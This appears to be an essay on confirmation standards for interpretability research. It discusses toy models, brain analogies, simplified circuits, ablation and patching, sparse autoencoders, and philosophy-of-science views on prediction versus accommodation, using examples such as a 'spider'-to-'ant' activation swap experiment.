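# Confirmation standards for simplified models and analogies of neural network internals

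## Toy models, analogies and simplified circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's aim as translating those computations into algorithms that a person can understand. Training produces the algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit its data, and nothing in the numbers indicates what any of them is for. Researchers therefore tend to reason about a network through something simpler, such as a tiny network that behaves similarly, a comparison with the brain, or a short list of internal parts that seem to produce most of the network's behavior. A simplification can suggest how the network operates, but researchers need further evidence to justify believing it, and they disagree about how much and what kind.

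The disagreement has practical consequences. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to break networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved toward nearer-term safety work, including investigating why a model behaved badly. Those investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, and a merely plausible account could mislead the people who rely on it.

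### A claim about a network's insides

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top continuation is "8". According to them, the model first represents the concept "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer, then uses that concept to get the number of legs. What evidence would show that this explanation is true?

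A readout of the model's internal state contains "spider" partway through the computation, but that alone is weak evidence that the model uses "spider" to reach its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, explains that the pattern could be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the top answer changed from "8" to "6".

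### Layers, weights and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, change with the input. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number.

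Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Each layer reads from this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Components called attention heads move information between token positions, while blocks of neurons transform the information at each position.

A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Much interpretability research assumes that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in this space, and that the activation extends further along that direction when the property is more strongly present. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find good support for the weak form, that some concepts are represented this way. The strong form, that all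 concepts are, is false for some models.

Researchers call these properties features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means the thing represented and sometimes the internal component that represents it. In the example above, the feature is the property of being about spiders, and the direction is how the network represents it.

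Gurnee and colleagues found their directions with a method that they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, and at each layer, it picks out the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. The swap then works on two directions at a time. Suppose an activation has only three entries, (5, 1, 7), and that the "spider" direction runs along the first entry and the "ant" direction along the second. The swap yields (1, 5, 7): the two amounts change places and the rest stays as it was. Real activations are far longer and real directions overlap, so the general formula is

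h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h.

Here h is the activation, V is a matrix whose columns are the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (V⁺h gives the amount of each direction in h), and σ swaps the two amounts.

### Ablation and patching

The swap is an intervention, an experiment in which a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, which can disrupt the network in artificial ways because later layers may never have received a zero there in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over many inputs.

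Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a procedure with three runs. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt "The capital of France is", which a competent model continues with "Paris", and stores the activations. In the corrupted run, "China" replaces "France" in the prompt, and the answer becomes "Beijing". The patched run uses the China prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the clean run. If the answer returns to "Paris", that activation carries information about the country that later layers use. If the answer stays "Beijing", the researcher tries another component.

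*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that an interpretability experiment might establish: that information is present in a network, that the network uses it, and what role a given component plays in that use. A readout supports only the first. An intervention can support the second, but it supports the third only if the researcher designs it to distinguish between competing accounts of that role.

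Interventions can also mislead. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head contributed nothing. Patching can instead overstate a component's role. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a known illusion in which an intervention changes the output through a normally dormant parallel pathway, and the researcher credits the wrong part of the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes more generally that a successful intervention does not necessarily validate an interpretation of the unmodified computation.

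The spider result holds up fairly well against these worries. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 prompts that each require an unspoken intermediate step, and Sonnet 4.5's top answer fit the swapped-in concept in 70 percent of trials. They also tested the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains a little of the answer "8", and that the swap works by introducing some "6". If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model determines the animal before the number. The failed trials are harder to interpret because the lens finds only approximate directions. A failure may reflect a poor direction or a model that reached its answer by another route.

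Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered the same rival explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also includes a commentary by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). He judged that the depth result rules it out for Claude. His team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but on prompts like the spider one, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the prompts were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Until someone tries harder prompts, the rival explanation can't be ruled out for Qwen.

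### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Directions often seem not to line up with single neurons, which makes them harder to find. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In one, each feature has its own direction at right angles to the rest, but these directions don't line up with neurons.

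*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a recent essay that Cammarata labels a working hypothesis, disputes how common neurons with several unrelated jobs are and argues that the field misread its classic examples. Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of these ends have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as a single job and how much weight faint activations get.

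In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations matter by ablating them in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each pass they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks, which are groups of neurons that the model uses selectively. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one role or one that dominated causally, though some were genuinely polysemantic. A long list of inputs that activate a neuron can therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron does, because many of those inputs may produce only weak activations with little effect.

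For several years the standard response to polysemantic neurons was to look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. In a common version,

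z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ small. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes heavy use of the list, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The entries of z are called latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W₂, and together these directions form a dictionary.

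The method produces a dictionary and, for any input, a short list of active latents. A researcher then has to work out what each latent stands for, typically by examining the inputs that activate it.

Dictionaries also reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for the refusal of harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat-formatted text had them. It is safer to treat a dictionary as a hypothesis about a network's features than as a complete list of them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition,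 since the most useful way to divide it into parts depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

### Three ways to simplify

Simplified accounts differ in how they relate to the target, the trained network that they are supposed to explain.

An analogy compares the target with a different kind of system. Gurnee and colleagues used global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many specialized brain processes can read. They looked for representations in the language model with similar properties, and the spider experiment was one of their tests. Finding some similarities does not establish others. For instance, the theory relies on loops of brain activity that sustain and rebroadcast a signal, while the broadcast in the language model takes place within a single pass from first layer to last. Nanda is persuaded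 that the model has an internal store for intermediate results, but he takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

A toy model is a simpler system of the same kind as the target. The term comes from physics. Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* gives the example of the Ising model, a drastically simplified magnet in which only neighboring atoms interact but which still changes abruptly at a critical temperature. Machine learning researchers can simplify the network, the data or both, and Liu calls all of these toy models. The term more often refers only to very simple, deliberately unrealistic systems built to study one phenomenon. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Even a complete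 understanding of this network would not show how a large language model works, because the larger model may do something else, or do the same thing for other reasons. Liu proposes moving from the toy model to the real one by changing one property at a time and watching for the point at which the behavior changes.

A simplified circuit is a reduced description of the target network itself. If we draw the network as a graph G = (V, E), with components V and connections E, a circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) that supposedly carries out one behavior. For example, a language model should continue "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with "Anna", and researchers have traced this ability in the small model GPT-2 to a group of interacting attention heads. These heads are part of the target, so no finding has to transfer from another system. It remains open whether the heads produce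 the behavior by themselves, on which inputs they do so, and how closely the circuit matches the whole network's behavior, a property called faithfulness.

### The network and the world

All three gaps concern whether an account is true of the network, which is easily confused with whether the network is a good model of the outside world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of orbiting planets, then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Its force predictions implied nonsensical laws of gravitation that differed between slices of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this happens, given that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

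Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb. If they are right, the network has the physics wrong, and an account that claimed to find Newton's law in its weights would be false even though the law is good physics. The standards of confirmation here apply to accounts of the network. Claims about planets, proteins or human language need their own evidence, even when they come from a well-understood network. As Hu and colleagues observe, a network may use computations quite unlike the processes that generated its training data, so a mechanism found inside it is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world.

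## The difference between suggesting a hypothesis and confirming it

Philosophers of science usually separate how someone arrives at a hypothesis from whether there is good reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton instead expected their methods both to produce new knowledge and to justify it. In the nineteenth century, it became widely accepted that a hypothesis is justified when its consequences match what researchers observe, regardless of how anyone thought of it. On that view, a toy model or an analogy can be an excellent source of ideas about a neural network, but those ideas still need to be tested.

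### Discovery and justification

The usual names for suggesting and confirming a hypothesis, the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach observed that people rarely think in the order that logic prescribes, so a description of their thinking, which he left to psychology, can't settle whether their conclusions are sound. To judge that, a philosopher needs a "rational reconstruction", an orderly argument that could replace the actual train of thought. Reichenbach compared how a mathematician finds a theorem with how the same mathematician presents it in public.

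Popper drew a sharper distinction in *The Problem of Induction*. He held that inventing a theory neither requires logical analysis nor is open to it, and that logic applies only once there is a theory to test.

If this is right, the origin of an idea counts neither for it nor against it. Researchers took the idea that Claude has a shared workspace from neuroscience. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from "8" to "6". The swap would still have this effect even if neuroscientists gave up the workspace theory. And if the swap had failed, strong evidence for the theory in brains would not have confirmed the claim about Claude.

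Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, objected that real research does not divide so neatly. One of his examples was oxygen, which he said had not been discovered before 1774 but had been by 1777. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley independently obtained the gas by heating solids, but Scheele did not publish his work until after 1777, and Priestley did not recognize the gas as a new one. Antoine Lavoisier then built a theory of combustion around it, though he did not think oxygen was an element. Kuhn concluded that the discovery was one long process that included observing the gas, working out what it was and revising the old theory.

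Kuhn's history is compatible with the distinction as long as discovery and justification are not treated as successive periods, and most philosophers who use the terms do not treat them that way. A team can refine a hypothesis and test it in the same week, and a reader can still ask which of the team's results would support the hypothesis if a stranger had proposed it. But the mixing Kuhn described creates a practical problem, because the observation that prompted a hypothesis can easily reappear in the published paper as evidence for it.

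### Two meanings of "plausible"

A researcher who has an idea must decide whether it is worth testing. Some philosophers treat this decision as a separate stage of research, called pursuit. Much of the value of analogies and toy models comes at this stage.

Darwin described this stage in a letter to J. S. Henslow of 8 May 1860, in which he defended himself against the geologist Adam Sedgwick, who had complained that natural selection departed from the inductive method. Darwin replied that physicists had been free to invent the ether, a hypothetical substance whose waves were supposed to be light, and that he should be just as free to invent natural selection. The analogy with domestic breeding, along with what naturalists knew about variation and the struggle for existence, made it "in some very slight degree in itself probable", he wrote. He could then test whether it explained a large number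 of facts about classification, embryology and the geographical distribution of species. He added that studying domestic varieties had led him to the hypothesis. By this account, the analogy gave him both the idea and a little initial probability, and the rest of its support had to come from the facts it explained. Some scholars dispute that his reasoning worked this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". The word can refer to a degree of probability, or it can mean that a hypothesis has passed an initial screening and deserves further inquiry, with no degree attached. In 1769, Priestley used an analogy with gravity to suggest that electric charges attract and repel by an inverse-square law. A hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and a hollow charged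 shell shows no electrical influence inside either. This argument singled out one law from the many compatible with what people then knew. It is more natural to read it as a reason to investigate that law than as an estimate of its probability.

A hypothesis can be worth investigating without being likely to be true, because the decision to investigate also depends on how interesting it is and how hard it is to test. If an experiment is easy to run, it makes sense to try ideas that will probably fail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can record every weight and activation of a network, which makes experiments unusually easy to design and repeat. The bar for investigating a hypothesis about a network can therefore be low, so a team's decision to investigate one is weak evidence that it is true.

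Wide interest in a hypothesis about large networks does not make it more probable. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, discuss grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. They counted 149 papers at one 2024 conference that mentioned grokking or one of two other well-known puzzles. Yet by mid-2025, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had not succeeded. They still consider such puzzles useful for testing broad theories of deep learning.

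The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that discovery had its own logic, and he described a common argument for taking a hypothesis seriously. When researchers find a surprising fact that a certain kind of hypothesis would make unsurprising, they have good reason to develop a hypothesis of that kind. Superposition entered interpretability in roughly this way, because polysemantic neurons are puzzling and superposition would make them unsurprising. Critics of Hanson replied that his pattern is too permissive, since several hypotheses usually explain the same fact. Polysemantic neurons, for example, can arise in at least three other ways. Hanson's argument therefore justifies looking for superposition, but finding more polysemantic neurons would not show that superposition causes them.

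### The Bayesian definition of confirmation

Bayesian philosophers represent degrees of belief as probabilities and define confirmation as an increase in probability:

E confirms H given K if and only if P(H | E, K) > P(H | K).

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and K is everything the researcher already accepts. P(H | K), called the prior, is the probability of H before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E, K) is its probability afterwards. E confirms H if it raises this probability at all, so evidence can confirm a hypothesis that remains improbable, whereas in ordinary speech "to confirm" means to settle a matter. How large the increase is and whether it matters that the prediction came before the evidence are separate questions.

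Arguments from analogy fit this definition badly. Suppose a researcher knows that the brain and a transformer both have many specialized processes that share a channel. She lists the similarities and infers that the transformer probably has some further property of the brain. Her list may be persuasive, but she already accepted everything on it. The list (E) therefore adds nothing to her background knowledge (K), so P(H | E, K) equals P(H | K) and the list does not confirm H by this definition.

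Bas van Fraassen argued against any rule that would let her simply become more confident after looking at the list. Someone who raises her probabilities by rule, without new evidence, will regard a series of bets as fair even though it is certain to lose her money.

An analogy can help earlier, when researchers set the prior. Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are one of the main ways to show that a new hypothesis is serious, meaning that its prior is high enough for later observations to make it the preferred one. This fits Darwin's "very slight degree". Other philosophers also let researchers revise a prior later, when a similarity they already knew about comes to seem more important. Archaeologists often reinterpret old finds this way. But the Bayesian rules don't limit such revisions, so two researchers can reach very different priors from the same analogy. Mary Hesse and others have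 proposed criteria for which similarities should count.

Discovering a similarity can provide new evidence for a hypothesis, unlike restating a known one. Nobody knew beforehand whether swapping two directions in Claude would change its answer as the workspace hypothesis predicted, so the result could raise the hypothesis's probability.

Training a toy network produces evidence about that network. This evidence raises the probability of a claim about a large language model only if our background knowledge includes some reason to expect the two networks to be alike in the relevant respect.

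### Embedded and autonomous toy models

In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue that how a toy model can help people understand its target depends on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory. The question arises because every toy model contains idealizations, which make some of its statements literally false. An idealization can leave out a feature of the target, such as the color of a pendulum, or deliberately distort the target, for instance by assuming that people are perfectly rational.

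A toy model is embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory. For example, a model of the solar system might contain only the sun and one planet, which attract each other according to Newton's laws. A student can derive from it that the planet's orbit is approximately an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The omissions do little harm, because an astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to add a missing body, such as Jupiter, and calculate how the orbit changes. The theory thus gives a reason to regard the simple model as approximately true.

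An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups of agents start at random positions on a grid. An agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbors belong to its own group. After a few steps the grid separates into blocks, even though no agent demands a segregated neighborhood. The model assumes that agents have no incomes, can always move, and know which group each neighbor belongs to. Researchers have no established theory of cities from which to calculate what would happen without these assumptions. Reutlinger and colleagues also doubt that anyone can dismiss the assumptions as irrelevant, since income may well affect where people live.

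The two kinds of model tend to support different kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation gives the factors that produce a phenomenon and must be at least approximately true, while a how-possibly explanation gives factors that could produce it. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that an embedded toy model yields how-actually understanding if the theory behind it justifies its idealizations in a way compatible with approximate truth. They argue that some autonomous models, including Schelling's, yield only how-possibly understanding.

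How-possibly models can still lead to better ones. In a toy economy by Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, two randomly chosen agents repeatedly pool all their money and divide it at random. The resulting income distribution resembles that of many real economies. Later researchers let the agents save part of their money, and the revised model fitted income data more closely. The original was useful as a heuristic because it gave researchers a starting point they could improve by removing a known falsehood.

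Making a model more realistic in this way also makes it harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, based on demographic records. It is much more realistic than Schelling's model, but too complex for a person to hold in mind. Similarly, a toy network made realistic by adding layers and real text ends up as hard to understand as the target.

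### Which kind is a toy neural network?

There is a good argument that toy networks are embedded. In its simplest form, training repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where θ is the list of all the weights, L is the network's error on its training data, ∇L is the direction in which the error increases fastest, and η is the step size. The same kind of rule governs a toy with a hundred weights and a model with hundreds of billions, and nobody has to infer it from observations, because engineers wrote it. Simon and colleagues say that deep learning openly displays its "equations of motion". By comparison, Schelling had no equation for the residents of Chicago.

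Researchers have also derived results from these equations that carry over to larger systems. Removing the nonlinear functions from a network leaves a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. For suitable data and starting weights, researchers can solve its training exactly. The solution shows that the network learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simpler functions before more complex ones. Theory has also helped engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one, by scaling the network's settings with its width in a particular way. Simon and colleagues add that the theory behind this method describes extremely wide networks and does not fully account for how well it works at practical sizes.

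The update rule, however, does not do for toy networks what Newton's laws do for the sun and one planet. If a researcher replaces artificial data with English text, she generally can't calculate from the rule which internal mechanisms will appear. She has to train the new network and examine it, because the rule's consequences are too complex to work out and no one has found a simple description of the structure of real data. Simon and colleagues report that each solvable nonlinear toy model captures part of how networks learn, but that no unified framework joins them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that networks are structurally transparent but their inner workings are not understood. Existing general theorems help explain why more data improves a network's performance, or show that large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, but they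 do not determine which method a given network has learned.

The update rule is also defined only in terms of weights, data and error. Interpretability researchers make claims about features and the circuits that use them, so someone has to relate those claims to the terms of the update rule. Simon and colleagues expect even a mature theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

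Whether a toy network is embedded therefore depends on the claim. It can be embedded for claims about learning rates or the order of learning, where researchers have derived results and checked them in larger networks, but it usually isn't for claims about features or learned algorithms. For those claims, a closer comparison seems to be an intermediate case that Reutlinger and colleagues mention, the MIT bag model in particle physics. Physicists have a well-confirmed theory of the quarks inside a proton, but at low energies it is so hard to solve that they depend on large computer simulations. The bag model treats the proton as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. It does not follow from the theory, and physicists justify it with an informal story about how the two connect. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such a model provides. Toy networks often have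 the same standing, because exact equations exist but researchers connect the toy network to them with an informal story instead of a derivation.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, uses networks of three to six on-off units to work out what integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, implies. Such toy models can show that a theory is coherent and make its predictions definite, but they can't show that the predictions are true. Likewise, a toy network built on the assumption that features are directions can't show that a language model's features are directions.

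It is safest to treat what a toy network reveals about features or algorithms as a how-possibly explanation until someone examines the target. Interpretability researchers can experiment on their target, which gives them an advantage over urban sociologists. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), a model provides a how-actually explanation only if at least some of its variables and dependencies correspond to real components and causal relations in the target; accurately predicting the target's behavior is not enough. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), which discusses models of social systems, recommends testing an explanation by intervening on the mechanism that the model proposes. In a language model, that means finding the supposed mechanism and changing it.

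### A heuristic that goes untested for years

Sometimes an idea guides a whole field for a long time before anyone tests it directly. Does its long service count as evidence?

In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms absorb and emit light much as tuning forks absorb and emit sound. For years they used this analogy to decide what to look for in spectra, the sets of separate lines that appear when the light from an element is spread out by color. They searched for groups of lines whose frequencies followed the pattern of a vibrating object. The analogy guided their research even though it was not true of atoms, as quantum theory later showed by explaining spectra in an entirely different way.

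A research program's success supports its guiding idea only if that success would have been less likely were the idea false. If researchers look only for what the idea suggests and keep the results that fit, they will probably accumulate such results whether or not the idea is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched as researchers produce data that conform to it. But an untested idea can also be useful when it fails. Kuhn argued that researchers notice an anomaly only when they know precisely what to expect, and a definite analogy gives them such expectations.

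Simon and colleagues list several guiding ideas in interpretability that they call core and often implicit assumptions. Three of these are that features correspond to directions, that researchers can trace a behavior to particular components, and that any one feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. A sparse autoencoder relies on the first and third, since it describes each activation as a sum of a few directions. It will return such a description whether or not the network works that way, so a dictionary full of readable latents is weaker support for those two assumptions than it may appear.

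When researchers tested the first assumption separately, it held for some concepts, but in some models it failed for others. Years of productive use had not revealed this limit.

### A model that proves something possible

Schelling's model is a counterexample to the belief that segregation can arise only from strong racist attitudes, even though it seems only to suggest a hypothesis about Chicago. Reutlinger and colleagues call this the modal function of a toy model, because the belief is about what is possible or necessary.

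A skeptic could answer that the model shows only what is possible on a grid. This objection is weaker against toy networks, because a trained toy network is a real network. If it does something, any claim that no network can do it is false.

Early analyses of very wide neural networks considered what happens as the number of neurons in each layer grows without limit. They found that training changes the network's outputs but barely changes its internal activations, so the network does not learn new features. These analyses scaled the final layer's weights in proportion to 1/√width. Several groups then used 1/width instead, and the network did learn features. This counterexample refuted the general claim that infinitely wide networks can't learn features, which would have been a natural conclusion from the earlier results.

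Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiply the output by 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions that the three neurons use. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, yet the error still falls. The experiment shows that both kinds of learning are possible in the same small network, but it does not settle what any particular network does. A researcher cannot tell from improvement on the task which kind is taking place, and has to look at the weights.

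A proof of possibility can nonetheless confirm a claim about the target, up to a limit. Let M be the statement that a mechanism is possible in networks like the target, and H the statement that the target uses it. H can't be true unless M is, so

P(H | K) = P(H | M, K) × P(M | K).

If a toy model proves M and has no other bearing on H, the last factor rises to 1 and the probability of H rises to P(H | M, K). The increase may be large for someone who had thought the mechanism almost impossible, but it is zero for someone who already accepted that it was possible. Further toy models that prove the same point add nothing. Any further support for H has to come from evidence that the target itself uses the mechanism.

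## Which successful predictions count as evidence

The usual evidence for a hypothesis about how a network works is a correct prediction about that network. Some correct predictions are much stronger evidence than others, and philosophers have long argued about whether it matters that the hypothesis came first. They contrast prediction with accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit facts already known.

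### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis, H, that a language model counts the open brackets in computer code along one direction in its activations. She first checks whether the model closes brackets correctly in new code. She expects it to do so with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.7 if H is false, since a capable model could keep count in some other way.

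She then derives a numerical prediction from H. In ordinary runs, she measures how far the activation moves along the direction when the code opens one more bracket. If H is true, pushing the activation twice that far should make the model write exactly two extra closing brackets. She gives this result a probability of 0.6 if H is true, because experiments can fail for other reasons, and 0.05 if H is false.

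Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The initial odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The correctly closed brackets multiply them by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, which raises the probability of H only from 0.2 to about 0.25. If the two results are independent both when H is true and when it is false, the two extra brackets multiply the odds by a further 0.6/0.05 = 12, which raises the probability to about 0.80. The extra brackets are much better evidence, even though H made them less likely than the correctly closed brackets, because they would have been surprising if H were false.

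The evidence is that strong only if she chose the layer in advance. Suppose she instead tried ten layers and reported whichever one worked. If H is false and each layer has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If H is true of one layer, that probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.75. The result now multiplies the odds of H by only 1.9, and the probability of H is about 0.39 instead of 0.80. Choosing the task or the measure of success afterwards weakens the evidence in the same way. She can correct for this by testing the chosen layer again on fresh data.

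### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo attributes the value of a prediction to how severely it tests a hypothesis. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it if the hypothesis were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives two examples that show why a test's severity need not depend on whether the hypothesis came before the data.

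In one example, a teacher adds up a class's exam scores and concludes that the average is x. She built this hypothesis from the data, but it has passed a very severe test, because the scores would hardly have given x if the true average were different. The other example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found some high correlations, but with so many pairs, a few were likely to turn up by chance. Anyone who picked them out afterwards and announced a discovery would not have tested the hypothesis severely. The researcher who tries ten layers is in a similar position.

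### Temporal novelty and use-novelty

In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos later required that evidence be unknown when the theory appeared. This makes the strength of evidence depend on when a fact happened to be discovered. Astronomers already knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit when Einstein developed general relativity, yet his explanation of it seems to be good evidence for the theory.

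Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity. Evidence is use-novel when a theory fits it but nobody built the theory to do so. John Worrall, who helped develop this idea, later explained it by dividing a theory into a core claim and free parameters, which the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not by itself fix the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself.

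In the bracket example, the distance per bracket is a free parameter. The ordinary runs used to set it do little to show that the model uses the direction, but the successful push does support that claim. On this view, confirmation depends on whether someone needed the evidence to arrive at the hypothesis. The order of events is irrelevant, as *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (Worrall, 2014) explicitly states.

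### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a statistical reason to be wary of accommodation. Real data contain errors, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. Someone who adjusts a theory until it fits every data point has overfitted the data, and the theory will probably predict new data badly.

One standard correction, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, estimates a model's predictive accuracy as

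log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a curve with three parameters has a log probability of −100 and one with ten parameters has −97. The flexible curve fits better, but it scores −107 against −103 for the simple one.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing only part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If we can inspect both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no difference how much each scientist saw beforehand. Otherwise, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit.

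### What survives the objection from logic

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and the extra support comes from that reason. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends only on how the two relate to each other and to everything else we know.

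Colin Howson developed this reply with probabilities. Suppose two rival hypotheses each have a prior probability of 0.2. One implies the observed result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives that result. A researcher who sets the parameter to fit the data now has a specific hypothesis with a prior of 0.02, so it remains a tenth as probable as its rival. This penalty for flexibility follows from the probabilities, regardless of which hypothesis came first.

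This reply seems right about an ideal reader who knows everything relevant, but actual readers often do not know how many versions of a hypothesis its authors tried, and a successful prediction can be evidence about that. Patrick Maher imagines someone who watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. We have no reason to trust this prediction. If someone else had correctly predicted all 99 results before the flips, we would suspect a reliable method and take their hundredth prediction seriously.

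The position that survives, weak predictivism, holds that prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a hypothesis that nobody adjusted to fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mentions Peter Achinstein's related suggestion that the real difference often lies in how researchers selected their evidence. For a paper about a network, a complete record of the layers, tasks and measures tried would therefore have much of the evidential value of an advance prediction.

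### Predictions about networks

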